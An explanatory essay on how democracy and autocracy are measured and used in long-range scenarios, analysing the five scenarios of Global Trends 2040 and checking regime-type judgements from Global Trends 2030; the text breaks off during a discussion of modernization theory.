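# Democracy and autocracy as variables in geopolitical foresight and in AI scenarios

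## What is regime type, and how can a scenario use it?

Regime type is the way a state's rulers gain, keep and lose power. Political scientists usually place governments somewhere between democracy, where rulers can lose office in a free and fair election, and autocracy, where they cannot. Governments, companies and research institutes publish long-range scenarios of world politics, many of which cover whether democracies or autocracies will do better. The best known is *Global Trends 2040*, which the US National Intelligence Council published in 2021. Scenarios about artificial intelligence have since covered the same question. To judge their answers, readers need to know what scenarios are for, how researchers tell a democracy from an autocracy, and the different ways a scenario can use that distinction.

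### Scenarios, drivers and axes

A scenario describes one way the future could turn out, or, in the words of the British Government Office for Science's handbook *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight*, "what the future might be like". A forecast goes further by predicting an outcome, ideally with a probability and a date, so events can show it to be wrong. The scenarios in a set contradict one another, so at most one can come close to what happens, and the author need not expect any of them. Foresight4Food, a network that applies these methods to food systems, calls scenarios built on two axes "illustrative rather than predictive" and recommends them for testing whether a policy would hold up over ten to twenty years. Scenarios can still be criticized on the facts, because each contains claims of the form "if this happens, that will follow", which can be false no matter which future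 occurs.

Suppose an energy ministry wants to plan its power stations for 2045. Its staff first list the drivers, the factors they expect to shape the future: an ageing population, the cost of batteries, rainfall, and neighbouring countries' willingness to trade electricity. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) advises teams to pick two drivers with large potential impact and high uncertainty. Ageing has a large impact but little uncertainty, so it goes into every scenario as background. The staff choose battery costs and cross-border trade, and each becomes a scenario axis, an uncertainty whose different values distinguish the scenarios in a set. Batteries can be cheap or expensive and borders can be open or closed to electricity trade, which gives four possible futures. Before building a new gas plant, the ministry might find that it would pay for itself only if batteries are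 expensive and borders are closed.

UN Global Pulse's *2x2 Matrix* teaches the same procedure, which is popular because a workshop can finish it in a day or so. But *2x2 Uncertainty*, on the research wiki Libarynth, warns that the technique tends to produce exaggerated versions of the present. Two axes also leave room for only two uncertainties, so an author who uses one for regime type has to leave out some other uncertainty.

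### What regime type does not cover

People often use "democracy" and "autocracy" to refer to three other properties of states. One is state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, whatever its regime type. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the annual survey of the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg, lists both Singapore and Haiti as autocracies in its country tables. Yet Singapore has one of the most effective civil services in the world, while armed gangs control much of Haiti's capital.

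Regime type is also separate from ideology. China's Communist Party and the Saudi royal family share almost no doctrine, but both rule without multiparty elections for the executive. The Polity IV Project's *Dataset Users' Manual*, the codebook of a long-running dataset on political institutions, likewise leaves state direction of the economy out of its definition of autocracy. According to the manual, most modern autocracies direct their economies heavily, but social democracies do too, so it treats state direction as a political choice.

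An alliance can include both democracies and autocracies. Hungary and Türkiye belong to NATO, and Nord and colleagues class both as autocracies at the end of 2025. Using "the democracies" in a scenario to mean the United States and its allies therefore mislabels some of those allies.

### Three ways to measure it

Polity scores the institutions of central government. Its coders give each country up to ten points for democracy and up to ten for autocracy, then subtract the autocracy score from the democracy score, which yields a scale from −10 to +10. Of the ten democracy points, four are for limits on the chief executive, three for competitive political participation, two for competitive selection of the executive, and one for open access to that selection. The manual lists civil liberties as an essential element of democracy, but the coders do not score them. In *The Polity Project*, the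 Center for Systemic Peace suggests calling countries that score −6 or below autocracies, those that score +6 or above democracies, and those in between "anocracies", or mid-range regimes. The National Intelligence Council used Polity scores in an earlier volume, *Global Trends 2030*.

Freedom House, a research and advocacy organisation in Washington, instead measures the freedoms that individuals enjoy in practice, which armed groups as well as governments can reduce. Its *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) gives each country 0 to 4 points on each of 25 indicators, with up to 40 points in total for political rights and 60 for civil liberties, and sorts countries into Free, Partly Free and Not Free. Burkina Faso, which had been under military rule since 2022, lost five points in 2025, partly because Islamist insurgents had imposed their religious practices on areas they controlled. This reduced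 people's freedom without changing how the country's rulers hold office.

V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and has two parts. The electoral part draws on five components: the right to vote, whether officials gain office through elections, freedom of association, freedom of expression, and clean elections. V-Dem combines the five by adding and by multiplying, then averages the two results, so high marks on four components cannot fully make up for a near-zero on the fifth. The liberal part covers the limits that courts and the legislature place on the executive, the rule of law, and equal civil liberties. Research assistants fill in the plainly factual items. For the rest, usually five to ten experts per country answer narrow questions, for example on vote buying or the harassment of journalists, and a statistical model adjusts for differences in how strictly they mark.

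These choices affect how the United States is classified. Freedom House gives it 81 points out of 100 for 2025 and the status Free. Nord and colleagues report that it lost its standing as a liberal democracy that year, for the first time in over fifty years, but still count it as a democracy. The Center for Systemic Peace gives it a Polity score of 0 from January 2025, "at the cusp of autocracy". Much of the gap arises because Polity's coders now rate the president's authority as unlimited. Under the weights in the Polity IV manual, moving from a fully constrained executive to an unlimited one lowers the score by seven points by itself. The Polity score is also the least settled of the three, because the published dataset stops at 2018 and its US government funding ended in 2020.

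### The current count, and what a two-way split hides

V-Dem's data also sort countries into four types. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the executive. An electoral autocracy holds them, but without enough freedom or fairness for the opposition to compete properly. In an electoral democracy the elections are free and fair, and a liberal democracy adds effective limits on the executive and equality before the law. Nord and colleagues give these figures for the end of 2025:

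| Type | Countries | Share of world population | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | 31 | 7% | Denmark, Japan, Chile |
| Electoral democracy | 56 | 19% | United States, Brazil, Ghana |
| Electoral autocracy | 57 | 46% | India, Hungary, Singapore |
| Closed autocracy | 35 | 28% | China, Saudi Arabia, Haiti |

That makes 87 democracies with 26 percent of the world's people and 92 autocracies with 74 percent. Thirteen of the democracies and eight of the autocracies are so close to the cutoff that measurement error could change their classification, so the true number of democracies could be from 74 to 95.

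The population shares depend heavily on India. Our World in Data, using the same classification, reports that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, and India's 1.4 billion people account for most of the drop. Counting India as a democracy would raise the democratic share from 26 percent to well over 40 percent. V-Dem does not regard India as a borderline case, but Freedom House places it in the middle, with 62 points and the status Partly Free.

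Classifying countries only as democracies or autocracies leaves out much of what a scenario author might need. The *Political Regimes of the World Database* (2020) separates autocracies into absolute monarchies, military rule, party-based rule, personalist rule and oligarchy, which differ in how leaders lose power and who succeeds them. A finer scale does not always help. The Polity score subtracts a government's autocracy points from its democracy points, so a government with one point for each gets the same score of 0 as a government with four for each. The version of the score that researchers use for comparisons over time also assigns 0 to countries with no functioning central authority. The Polity IV manual calls the middle of the scale "somewhat muddled". A claim that mid-range regimes are unstable may therefore be partly based on countries whose governments have already collapsed.

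### Is the world becoming less democratic?

Many scenarios assume widespread democratic backsliding, a gradual weakening of elections, civil liberties or limits on the executive in a democracy. Little and Meng's *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) questions whether this is happening on a global scale. It points out that most of the evidence comes from expert judgement, which alarming news may influence. V-Dem's model can correct for one expert who is stricter than the others, but it assumes that each expert's standards stay constant over time.

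Little and Meng therefore collected indicators that do not depend much on judgement. Ruling parties lost elections about as often in 2020 as in 2000, and winners' shares of votes and seats had, if anything, shrunk. Leaders reached their term limits 234 times between 2000 and 2018. They made a serious attempt to stay on in 60 of those cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend. More journalists were in jail, but fewer were murdered. Little and Meng argued that if leaders everywhere were dismantling democracy, more of them should be winning elections.

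V-Dem researchers Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues replied in the same journal with *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They reasoned that if experts had become more pessimistic in general, scores would have fallen for most countries and on most indicators together. Between 2012 and 2022, 32 countries fell significantly on the electoral index, 11 rose, and more than 100 did not move. Censorship and the repression of civil society worsened most often, while indicators such as vote buying hardly changed. Experts can also revise their old scores, but fewer than 1.4 percent did so on any given question, and the revisions did not lean towards pessimism. The researchers also argued that many of the objective indicators proposed as an alternative set so low a bar that a government can do serious damage before its score drops, and that modern autocrats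 take care to avoid the violations that are easy to count.

In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng accept that their indicators miss things, but they still ask a good question: if leaders have been weakening rights to stay in power, why are they not staying longer? They also observe that none of V-Dem's tests could detect a slow change in standards if all experts changed theirs in the same way, and Knutsen and colleagues concede that the model would probably miss it.

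Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested whether thinking about the global trend biases experts' ratings of their own country. They surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, 88 percent of whom believed that democracy had declined worldwide. About half, chosen at random, were asked to think about the global trend before rating the trend in their own country. Their ratings averaged 0.31 on a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), compared with 0.35 for the others, a difference that chance could easily produce. Oddly, the same prompt did make them more pessimistic about their country's restaurants. The result is evidence against a bias that a reminder can trigger. It is weaker evidence against a drift in standards over ten years, because both groups had lived through the same decade of news.

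A middle position looks most defensible for the years up to about 2020. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024) used observable facts to predict scores on the expert-based indices, and found either no change or a modest decline that began later than some of the indices suggest. On V-Dem's figures, the average country's score has fallen only about a tenth from its 2012 peak of 0.41, although Nord and colleagues now find that drop statistically significant. They find steeper declines when they weight countries by population (30 percent since 2003) or by economic output (over 36 percent since 2000), but a few very large states drive those declines.

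The United States in 2025 shows how the two camps can assess the same country differently. Nord and colleagues find that the measured strength of legislative constraints on the president fell by a third in a single year, while the electoral components stayed stable. Little and Meng's indicators would have registered almost none of this decline, because they cover election results and the written rules on term limits, succession and dismissal.

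### Four roles in a scenario

Regime type can enter a scenario in four ways, and each asks for a different kind of support.

A set of scenarios can use regime type as an axis that varies between futures: "In two of the four futures most large states still hold competitive elections in 2045, and in the other two they do not." The author has to show only that both values are possible and that the difference matters. Using regime type this way does not imply that either value is more likely or better.

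A scenario can use regime type as a cause to explain who succeeds: "Because a free press and independent courts expose failing projects early, the democracies develop better technology and grow faster." This empirical claim is hard to support because rich countries with capable governments are often democracies too. The scenario writer needs a reason to think that elections, courts or the press cause the success, rather than wealth or state capacity.

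When regime type is an outcome, other forces produce it, as in "After ten years of food shortages, generals govern five countries that had held free elections since the 1990s." Such a scenario is mainly about the other driver, in this case food shortages. The dispute over how to measure democracy matters most for this use, because the scenario must start from some estimate of how democratic countries are now and how fast that is changing.

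A scenario can use regime type as a label for one side in a rivalry, as in "The democratic bloc stops selling advanced chips to the autocratic bloc." One test is to replace the two blocs with "Washington's partners" and "Beijing's partners." If the story stays the same, it doesn't depend on how any of these states choose their rulers, and Hungary and Türkiye can belong to the first group.

Authors often give regime type two of these roles at once, which can make a scenario set inconsistent. For example, a grid might have democracy or autocracy on one axis and fast or slow growth on the other. If the author also argues that democracy causes growth, that argument makes two of the four scenarios unlikely, the fast-growing autocracies and the slow-growing democracies. Either the causal claim is weaker than it sounds, or the set effectively contains only two scenarios.

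## How does Global Trends 2040 treat democracy and autocracy?

The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* uses regime type as a cause, an outcome and a label, but not as a formal scenario axis. The Council, a group of senior analysts working under the US director of national intelligence, published it in March 2021 as the seventh and last volume in a series designed to help policymakers early in each administration, when they write a national security strategy. Contractors ran simulations, scenario exercises and workshops for the project, according to the Council's *GT 2040 Acknowledgements*. In the foreword, the Council describes the scenarios as possibilities rather than predictions and says the views are its own, not those of the US intelligence agencies as a whole.

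### Forces, dynamics and scenarios

Global Trends 2040 has three layers. The bottom layer covers structural forces in demographics, the environment, economics and technology. The Council chose these four areas because they affect nearly every country and because existing data let analysts project them with reasonable confidence. The middle layer, "emerging dynamics", covers how people and leaders respond to those forces within societies, within states and between states. Human choices make this layer less certain. The top layer consists of five scenarios for 2040.

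Regime type enters in the middle layer, so the National Intelligence Council treats it mainly as something that ageing, debt, climate damage and new technology act on. In the regional annex, for example, the Council projects that GDP per head in Latin America and the Caribbean will rise from $13,400 in 2020 to $18,900 in 2040, although it has less confidence in such figures than in its population projections. It counts the region's governments by V-Dem regime type only for 2020, listing 3 liberal democracies, 16 electoral democracies, 5 electoral autocracies and 1 closed autocracy.

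*Charting the Future Amid Uncertainty*, the Council's introduction to the scenarios, lists the three questions they grew out of: how severe the coming global challenges are, how states and other actors engage with the world, and what states prioritize. None of them is about how rulers gain or lose power. Even two possible answers to each question would give eight combinations, of which the Council wrote up five. In *Renaissance of Democracies*, *A World Adrift* and *Competitive Coexistence*, global problems worsen gradually and the rivalry between the United States and China shapes most of world politics. In *Separate Silos* and *Tragedy and Mobilization*, severe shocks make that rivalry less central.

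The three rivalry scenarios differ mainly in whether the democracies, China, or both do well. The United States stays democratic and China stays autocratic in all three, so regime type hardly varies between them. The scenarios vary more in how much a country gains or loses by being a democracy or an autocracy.

### The chapter on states

The Council's chapter on states, part of *Emerging Dynamics*, begins with the gap between what people demand and what governments can deliver. Better education and cheap communication have made people more effective at pressing their demands, and past prosperity has raised their expectations. Governments face slower growth, heavy debt, changing populations, climate damage and technology that changes faster than policy. The Council expects the gap to widen and cause more polarization, populism and protest, and in the worst cases state collapse.

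Global Trends 2040 argues that public pessimism affects democracies and autocracies alike. Its main figure comes from surveys in 18 Latin American and Caribbean countries, where average satisfaction with how democracy was working fell from 59 percent in 2010 to 40 percent in 2018. The surveys are good evidence of discontent in democracies but provide little evidence about autocracies, since 19 of the 25 governments the annex lists for the region are democracies.

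The National Intelligence Council sees a high risk that democracy will keep eroding for at least a decade. It cites Freedom House, which found that 2020 was the fifteenth consecutive year of decline, and V-Dem, which found that 34 percent of the world's people lived in countries becoming less democratic and 4 percent in countries becoming more democratic. In the older Western democracies, the Council blames distrust of established parties and anxiety about jobs, status and immigration, which help illiberal leaders win office. In newer democracies, it blames weak state capacity, corruption, inequality and politically powerful armies. It adds that China and Russia support illiberal governments, partly by sharing tools for digital repression. The Council cites a study in which 60 of 75 declining democracies eventually became autocracies, but it allows that the current decline may be a temporary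 setback in a century-long advance.

The Council expects autocracies to face problems too. Many may adapt less well than democracies, so a long period of apparent calm can end in sudden, violent change. Protests toppled 10 authoritarian regimes between 2010 and 2017, and another 19 lost power in elections, which often followed mass protests. Regimes that pay their supporters out of oil or mineral revenue are vulnerable when prices fall. Cheap digital surveillance has made autocracies more durable, but the same technology helps their opponents organize.

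The chapter's most useful distinction is between kinds of autocracy. Personalist regimes, in which one person or a small group holds power, grew from 23 percent of dictatorships in 1988 to 40 percent in 2016. Part of that rise may reflect the disappearance of other dictatorships, since many communist and military regimes fell soon after 1988. The Council considers personalist regimes more corrupt and erratic than other dictatorships, more prone to start wars and less likely to prepare for a change of leader. It sees China and Saudi Arabia moving in that direction. The category gives a scenario author something more specific to work with than "autocracy" does, because a leader without an agreed successor creates a foreseeable crisis.

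According to the Council, whether democracy or autocracy gains ground depends on how well governments perform. Governments that adapt, provide security and deliver prosperity will keep their legitimacy, and those that fail will face demands for a different system. Democracies also draw legitimacy from fair and inclusive procedures, which autocracies find harder to match. This account mostly describes how performance affects regime type. Arguing that democracies will perform better requires the further claim that regime type affects performance.

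The National Intelligence Council expects democracy's long-run advance or retreat to depend partly on which major powers grow faster, how they try to influence politics abroad, and how strongly the Western and Chinese models compete for followers. It also treats regime type as a cause of conflict, listing democratic decline and the rise of personalist rule among the factors that make war between major powers more likely. The chapter on international relations, where this list appears, often contrasts China with a Western coalition led by the United States, but the Council expects fewer exclusive ideological dividing lines than in the Cold War. In its account, the autocracies do not form a bloc with a shared programme, because Russia promotes traditional values and wants to dominate much of Eurasia, while China wants the world to accept one-party rule and its own economic model.

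### Democracies pull ahead

*Renaissance of Democracies* is the only one of the five scenarios in which democracy clearly spreads. Its story has six links:

1. The success of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020–21 draws attention to science. Research institutes, government agencies, non-profit groups and companies in the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, share more information and coordinate their work on AI, biotechnology and other fields.
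2. Over the next ten years, this research produces a series of major technical advances.
3. The advances raise productivity and set off an economic boom.
4. Governments with more money and better technology provide better services and security.
5. The same governments fight corruption and become more transparent. Public trust recovers and social divisions ease.
6. Developing countries conclude that democracies cope better with global problems. Brazil, India, Indonesia and Nigeria "fully embrace transparent democracy".

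Meanwhile, China completes its crackdown on Hong Kong in 2022 and begins a decade of harsher repression. Leading scientists and entrepreneurs from China and Russia seek asylum in the United States and Europe. By 2029 China is in the middle-income trap, meaning its growth has stalled before it became rich. By the mid-2030s the United States and its allies lead in AI, robotics, biotechnology and energy storage, and set international standards for these technologies.

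Regime type matters most in the first two links, where open societies do better research. The next two could happen in any country that grew fast and spent the proceeds well, including an autocracy such as Singapore. The scenario therefore depends heavily on the claim that open societies innovate better, which the Council supports with little argument. It contrasts a "culture of collaboration" in open societies with repression in China and Russia. Its chapter on states gives another reason, that authoritarian governments have historically innovated less because they misallocated resources. The group of countries in the first link, the OECD, is also not made up only of democracies, since it includes Hungary and Türkiye.

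The Council also gives the autocracies several handicaps that have little to do with how their rulers hold power. China has an ageing population, high debt and an inefficient state-directed economy, though state direction is a policy choice rather than part of regime type. Russia has a stagnating workforce and depends on energy exports. The Council warns that ageing will also constrain growth in Japan, South Korea and Europe, so this problem affects both sides. Of the causes of decline listed for China and Russia, repression and infighting among the Russian elite after Vladimir Putin have the clearest connection to regime type.

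Soon after publication, Aftergood (2021), in *A Resurgence of Democracy in 2040?*, pointed out that the Council had not defended, or even stated, all of the scenario's assumptions. Writing for the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation in Washington, he noted that talented people fleeing repression would need somewhere to go. US immigration rules at the time made it hard for foreign AI students and professionals to stay, while China was offering them money. He thought such mismatches could make the scenario useful by showing which policies would have to change for it to come true. This seems right, and it applies to the scenario's other links too. A government that wanted this future could check, for instance, whether its research agencies share information with their counterparts abroad.

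Aftergood also doubted that openness guarantees a technological lead. He cited a study for the US Army that described many innovative Russian applications of robotics, despite the government's suppression of dissent. The example shows that a repressive state can innovate in a field its army cares about. The scenario depends on the broader claim that repression slows innovation across a whole economy over decades, which the example does not refute.

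A causal chain also becomes less likely with each uncertain link added. Suppose, for illustration, that the first of six links has an 80 percent chance of happening and each later one has an 80 percent chance given the links before it. All six would then happen only about 26 percent of the time. Readers should therefore not assume that a scenario is likely because each step sounds plausible. This is not an objection to the Council's scenario, which the Council never offered as a forecast.

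A country can become more democratic without following Washington, but none of the five scenarios in *Global Trends 2040* has democracy spreading while American influence shrinks. In *The U.S. Intelligence Community's Harrowing Take on Our Possible Futures* (2021), a column on the Council on Foreign Relations website, Stewart Patrick called the report the most explicit volume of its series in conceding a "post-American world". The main chapters support this reading, because the intelligence analysts expect no single state to dominate in every region and field. The scenario that departs furthest from that expectation is *Renaissance of Democracies*, where US leadership is central to success. An opinion article in The Hill described this scenario as a restoration of the liberal, rules-based international order, but such an order concerns relations between states rather than how each state is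 governed.

### China pulls ahead

*A World Adrift* starts with a slow and inefficient vaccine rollout, after which many economies never fully recover. By the late 2020s, debt, the cost of ageing populations and repeated climate disasters have crowded out spending on education, infrastructure and research. Hardship and social media deepen social divisions. Democracies in particular alternate between deadlock and wild policy swings, which discourages investment. North America and Europe enter a slump that many compare to Japan's in the 1990s.

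China has many of the same problems but adapts better. The National Intelligence Council gives four reasons: Chinese society is more cohesive and trusting, the central leadership can change course quickly, the government has a record of providing jobs and services, and the political system silences rival voices. China becomes the world's largest economy by 2030 and builds a sea wall at Shanghai that other countries envy. By 2035 it has forced Taiwan into talks on unification. However, it does not lead the world, partly because it does not want to and partly because few governments want a Chinese-led order.

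Repression therefore helps China in *A World Adrift* and holds it back in *Renaissance of Democracies*. Two scenarios may end differently, but the same cause should have the same effect in both unless the report explains why the effect changes.

The two scenarios could be reconciled if autocracy helps a state carry out a known task, such as building a sea wall, but hurts it when growth depends on discoveries that nobody can plan. Technology fails to solve the world's problems in *A World Adrift*, so a country loses less by being bad at discovery than it would in *Renaissance of Democracies*, where discovery drives everything else. In the chapter on states, the National Intelligence Council credits some autocracies with faster and more flexible responses to new challenges and faults autocracies in general for weak innovation, but it never combines these points into a rule. Such a rule would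 have given researchers a claim to test, for example by comparing autocracies' records in construction and in basic science.

The comparison proves little about regime type, because too much else differs between the scenarios. The vaccine rollout succeeds in one and drags on in the other, before politics in either country has had much time to matter. China's ageing and debt help to stop its growth in *Renaissance of Democracies*, but China can overcome similar pressures in *A World Adrift*. Of the Council's four reasons for Chinese success, only central direction and repression concern regime type. The other two are a record of delivering services, which is closer to state capacity, and high social trust, which some democracies also have. *A World Adrift* also does not show autocracies in general doing well. Russia becomes an increasingly weak partner of China, and the Council describes no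 autocracy besides China that prospers because of its political system.

### When regime type decides less

In *Competitive Coexistence*, neither system performs better than the other. In the late 2020s, popular frustration with weak economies leads OECD countries to revive free-market policies, and a G7 meeting in 2031 endorses freer trade, simpler taxes and less regulation. The United States and China decide that they need each other's markets and agree to protect their most important common economic interests. Both prosper, even though China keeps the closed, state-directed economic model that the Council calls inefficient in *Renaissance of Democracies*.

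Regime type serves mostly as a label in this scenario. The two powers lead rival "communities of common values", one based on autocratic control, state direction and surveillance, the other on democracy, private enterprise and free information. The trade deal, the influence operations and the dispute over the South China Sea would be the same if the Council had called the two camps "Washington's partners" and "Beijing's partners". Russia after Putin even supports the G7's economic programme, though the scenario doesn't indicate that it has become a democracy. In both camps, competition leads people to rally behind their governments and eases social divisions a little.

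In *Separate Silos*, regime type is an outcome. Job losses, trade disputes, disease and terrorism lead states to put up barriers by the early 2030s. Separate blocs form around the United States, China, the European Union, Russia and India, so the main democracies are not in a single bloc. China and Iran tighten their existing internet controls. States that once argued for an open internet then build closed networks, partly to keep out unwanted ideas. By 2040 only the United States and a few close allies have anything like an open internet.

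To keep order at home, states adopt "mixed political models combining elements of democracy and authoritarianism", with more surveillance and perhaps more repression. For a democracy, this would be backsliding. The National Intelligence Council does not explain which democratic elements an autocracy would adopt, or why. Large countries with plenty of resources, few nearby enemies and defensible borders, such as the United States and Canada, adapt most easily, regardless of regime type. Innovation declines because countries can no longer attract foreign talent or collaborate across borders. Democracies owe their advantage in *Renaissance of Democracies* to talented immigrants, so a democracy that closed its borders could lose that advantage even if its elections did not change.

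*Tragedy and Mobilization* begins with a global famine in the early 2030s, after failing fisheries and poor harvests. Unrest brings down leaders and regimes, and three days of violence over rumoured bread shortages kill thousands in Philadelphia. A worldwide youth movement demands action on the environment. Green parties win elections in several European countries between 2034 and 2036, and the European Union starts a campaign at the United Nations for much more aid to poor countries. China has suffered badly from the famine and wants to calm its cities, so the Communist Party supports the campaign and presents it as a patriotic mission.

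In this scenario, regime type affects how public anger influences the government. European voters replace their leaders, while Chinese leaders change policy because they fear unrest. Both adopt the same policy, and China does so before the United States, Canada and Australia, which join slowly as environmental parties win elections there. An autocracy can apparently respond to the public as fast as a democracy when hunger threatens the regime's survival. It might not respond to a quieter demand, because a ruling party can ignore complaints that don't lead to protests.

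The National Intelligence Council attributes resistance to the new programme to dependence on fossil fuels, not to autocracy. The resisters it names are Russia, Iran and some Gulf states. All are autocracies that produce oil or gas, so these examples alone are not enough to separate the two explanations. Canada is slightly more informative because it is a democracy and a large oil exporter. It joins the programme, but slowly and against domestic opposition.

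### The futures the Council left out

At the end of its chapter on states, Global Trends 2040 lists several possible changes in how people govern themselves. Cities or private companies might take over much of the work of national governments. Democracy might revive if it proves more adaptive. Or the world might succumb to an "authoritarian wave", partly inspired by China's combination of capitalism, technology and authoritarian rule.

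*Global Trends 2040* devotes a full scenario to democratic revival but none to an authoritarian wave. China gains power in *A World Adrift*, but the Council does not describe other countries copying its political system. *Separate Silos* comes closest, with one key takeaway about mixed regimes and surveillance. Yet the chapter on states identifies continued democratic erosion as a high risk, so a planner might reasonably have expected a scenario showing where that erosion leads. The chapter and the scenarios are still compatible, since democracy could erode through the 2020s and recover in the 2030s, and five scenarios cannot cover everything. But a government that tested its policies only against these five would learn little about a world in which most of its current democratic partners had become autocracies.

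The scenarios also leave out leadership succession in China, although two of them mention Russia after Putin. The Council warns that personalist regimes rarely plan for succession and that China is becoming more personalist. Xi Jinping would turn 87 in 2040, and a struggle over who should follow him could change any of the three rivalry scenarios.

The table below gives the role that regime type plays in each scenario, the effect that the Council assumes, and the result.

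| Scenario | Role of regime type | Assumed direction of effect | Outcome in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Renaissance of Democracies* | Cause, then outcome as other countries imitate the democracies | Openness speeds innovation and growth; repression slows them | The United States and its allies lead; democracy spreads; China and Russia stagnate |
| *A World Adrift* | Cause, mixed with social trust and state capacity | Central direction and repression help China adapt; factional politics paralyses democracies | China dominates Asia, but no country leads the world |
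| *Competitive Coexistence* | Label for two rival camps | None on growth: both systems prosper | The United States and China trade heavily and compete for influence; the risk of major war is low |
| *Separate Silos* | Outcome of insecurity and closed borders | Insecurity pushes states towards mixed regimes; size, resources and geography decide who copes | Rival blocs, less trade and innovation, more surveillance |
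| *Tragedy and Mobilization* | Minor cause: elections or fear of unrest carry public pressure to leaders | Little on the final policy; dependence on fossil fuels explains resistance | The European Union and China lead a coalition on food, climate and poverty |

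## How well have long-range judgements about democracy and autocracy held up?

Most of the events in *Global Trends 2040* are too far in the future to check, so the National Intelligence Council's earlier *Global Trends 2030* offers a better test. It gives figures on regime type, lists countries its analysts considered at risk, and estimates roughly when China would reach an income at which countries often democratize. It was published in December 2012, and about fourteen of the eighteen years it covers have passed.

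### Mid-range regimes

The Council named two kinds of country that tend to be unstable. One is the mid-range regime, which it defined as scoring between 5 and 15 on a 20-point version of the Polity scale, equivalent to −5 to +5 on the usual scale. The Council put about 50 countries in this band and expected many countries to still be "zig-zagging" towards democracy in 2030. It thought transitions would be more likely to last where incomes were higher and the share of young people was falling.

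A footnote lists 52 mid-range countries. The list looks like a projection for 2030 rather than a count for 2012, because it includes China, Vietnam, Laos and Cuba. All four had a Polity score of −7 in 2012, which is 3 on the Council's scale and below the mid-range band. If so, the Council's baseline already included China becoming noticeably less autocratic by 2030.

The judgement about zig-zagging has held up well. Nord and colleagues count 44 countries that were becoming less democratic at the end of 2025 and 18 that were becoming more democratic. In 20 of the 44, the decline had begun within five years of a democratic advance, and in 10 of the 18, the advance had begun within five years of a decline. In total, 30 of the 62 countries had begun their current shift within five years of one in the opposite direction.

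The list also included some of the countries where governments later fell. In a commentary printed with Nord and colleagues' report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators attribute a recent drop in rule by elected officials largely to coups and other forcible takeovers, and name Mali, Chad, Burkina Faso, Niger, Myanmar and Afghanistan. Four of the six are on the Council's list, which covers less than a third of the world's countries. Six cases are too few to prove much, since a random list of the same length would include at least four of them about one time in fourteen.

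The Council did worse with countries above the band. Hungary, Türkiye, India and the United States all had Polity scores of 9 or 10 in 2012, and V-Dem has since recorded large declines in all four. A warning system focused on the middle of the scale misses declines that start at the top. The Council did see some danger for countries that were poor for their level of democracy, and it mentioned Sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and South Asia. Events in the Sahel, El Salvador and Nicaragua fit that warning. But the Council treated India as an apparent exception to the rule that very poor democracies are unstable, and it gave no comparable warning for rich democracies.

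### The democratic deficit

The other unstable kind of country has a democratic deficit, meaning that its economic and social development is ahead of its level of democracy. The Council identified such countries with International Futures, a computer model developed at the University of Denver that projects population, education, income and government for most of the world's states. In outline, the modellers work out how democratic countries with a given income and education usually are, then subtract a particular country's actual level of democracy. If countries at some level of development average 15 on the 20-point scale and one of them scores 3, its deficit is 12 points.

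The model highlighted eleven countries: Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Saudi Arabia, Oman, Kuwait, Iran, Kazakhstan, Azerbaijan, China and Vietnam. None of them was a democracy in V-Dem's classification at the end of 2025. Kuwait had moved further from democracy because its emir suspended the elected parliament in 2024. The National Intelligence Council thought that some governments in the Gulf and the wider Middle East might hold off demands for change as Singapore had, by keeping people prosperous and avoiding open violence, but considered it "very unlikely that many or all will." All six Gulf monarchies had held off demands for change by the end of 2025.

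The Council also expected deficits to signal unrest, whether or not democracy followed, and slightly more evidence supports this judgement. Kazakhstan and Iran both faced deadly uprisings in 2022, though both regimes survived.

When a country is less democratic than its level of development predicts, pressure may be building against its government, as the Council assumed when it compared such deficits to tinder. Alternatively, the modellers may have left out whatever keeps the country autocratic, in which case the gap can last indefinitely. The second explanation is more likely for most of the eleven countries, because nine of them depend heavily on oil or gas, which lets a ruler pay for public services and loyal supporters without taxing people much. China and Vietnam are a better test of the theory, because their incomes come from industry and an increasingly educated workforce.

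### China and the $15,000 threshold

The Council expected China's GDP per head to pass $15,000 within about five years, measured at purchasing power parity, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries. It called that level "often a trigger for democratization", especially in a country with good education and few young people.

The economic half of this was right. The OECD's *Country statistical profiles* (2019) put China at $14,350 in 2015 and $15,412 in 2016. Adjusting the threshold for US inflation since 2012 moves the date to 2017, still within the five years. By 2024 the figure was $27,132, according to StatisticsTimes' *GDP per capita of China*.

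The political half of the prediction has not come true. China became more autocratic while its income per head nearly doubled. V-Dem has classed it as a closed autocracy throughout the period, and Nord and colleagues place it in the bottom group of eleven countries for 2025, along with North Korea, Afghanistan and Eritrea. In 2018 the Chinese legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency.

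The Council never forecast a democratic China, but it did include "a democratic or collapsed China" in a table of potential "black swans", alongside a severe pandemic and the break-up of the European Union. It also noted that many experts expected a more democratic China to be more nationalistic, at least at first, and to have worse relations with its neighbours, so it did not treat democratization as purely a gain for the United States.

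However, an event cannot be both a black swan and the usual result of an income that China was about to reach. "Often" might mean a 50 percent chance over ten years, while "black swan" suggests 5 percent or less. Readers of the governance chapter would have prepared for a different China from readers of the table, and neither group could have said afterwards that the Council was wrong.

### Does income bring democracy?

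Modernization theory claims that growth leads to democracy. Its classic statement is Seymour Martin Lipset's *Some Social Requisites of Democracy* (1959), which compared countries in Europe, the English-speaking world and Latin America and found that the more democratic ones were on average richer, more industrial, more urban and better educated. Lipset reasoned that education makes people more tolerant of their opponents and that a large middle class favours moderate parties. He also argued that losing office matters less in a rich country, because a defeated politician can still live well.

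Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi pointed out in *Modernization: Theories and Facts* (1997) that two processes could produce the correlation between income and democracy. Dictatorships might become democracies as they grow richer. Or countries might become democracies at any income, for reasons unrelated to growth, while only the richer ones stay democratic.

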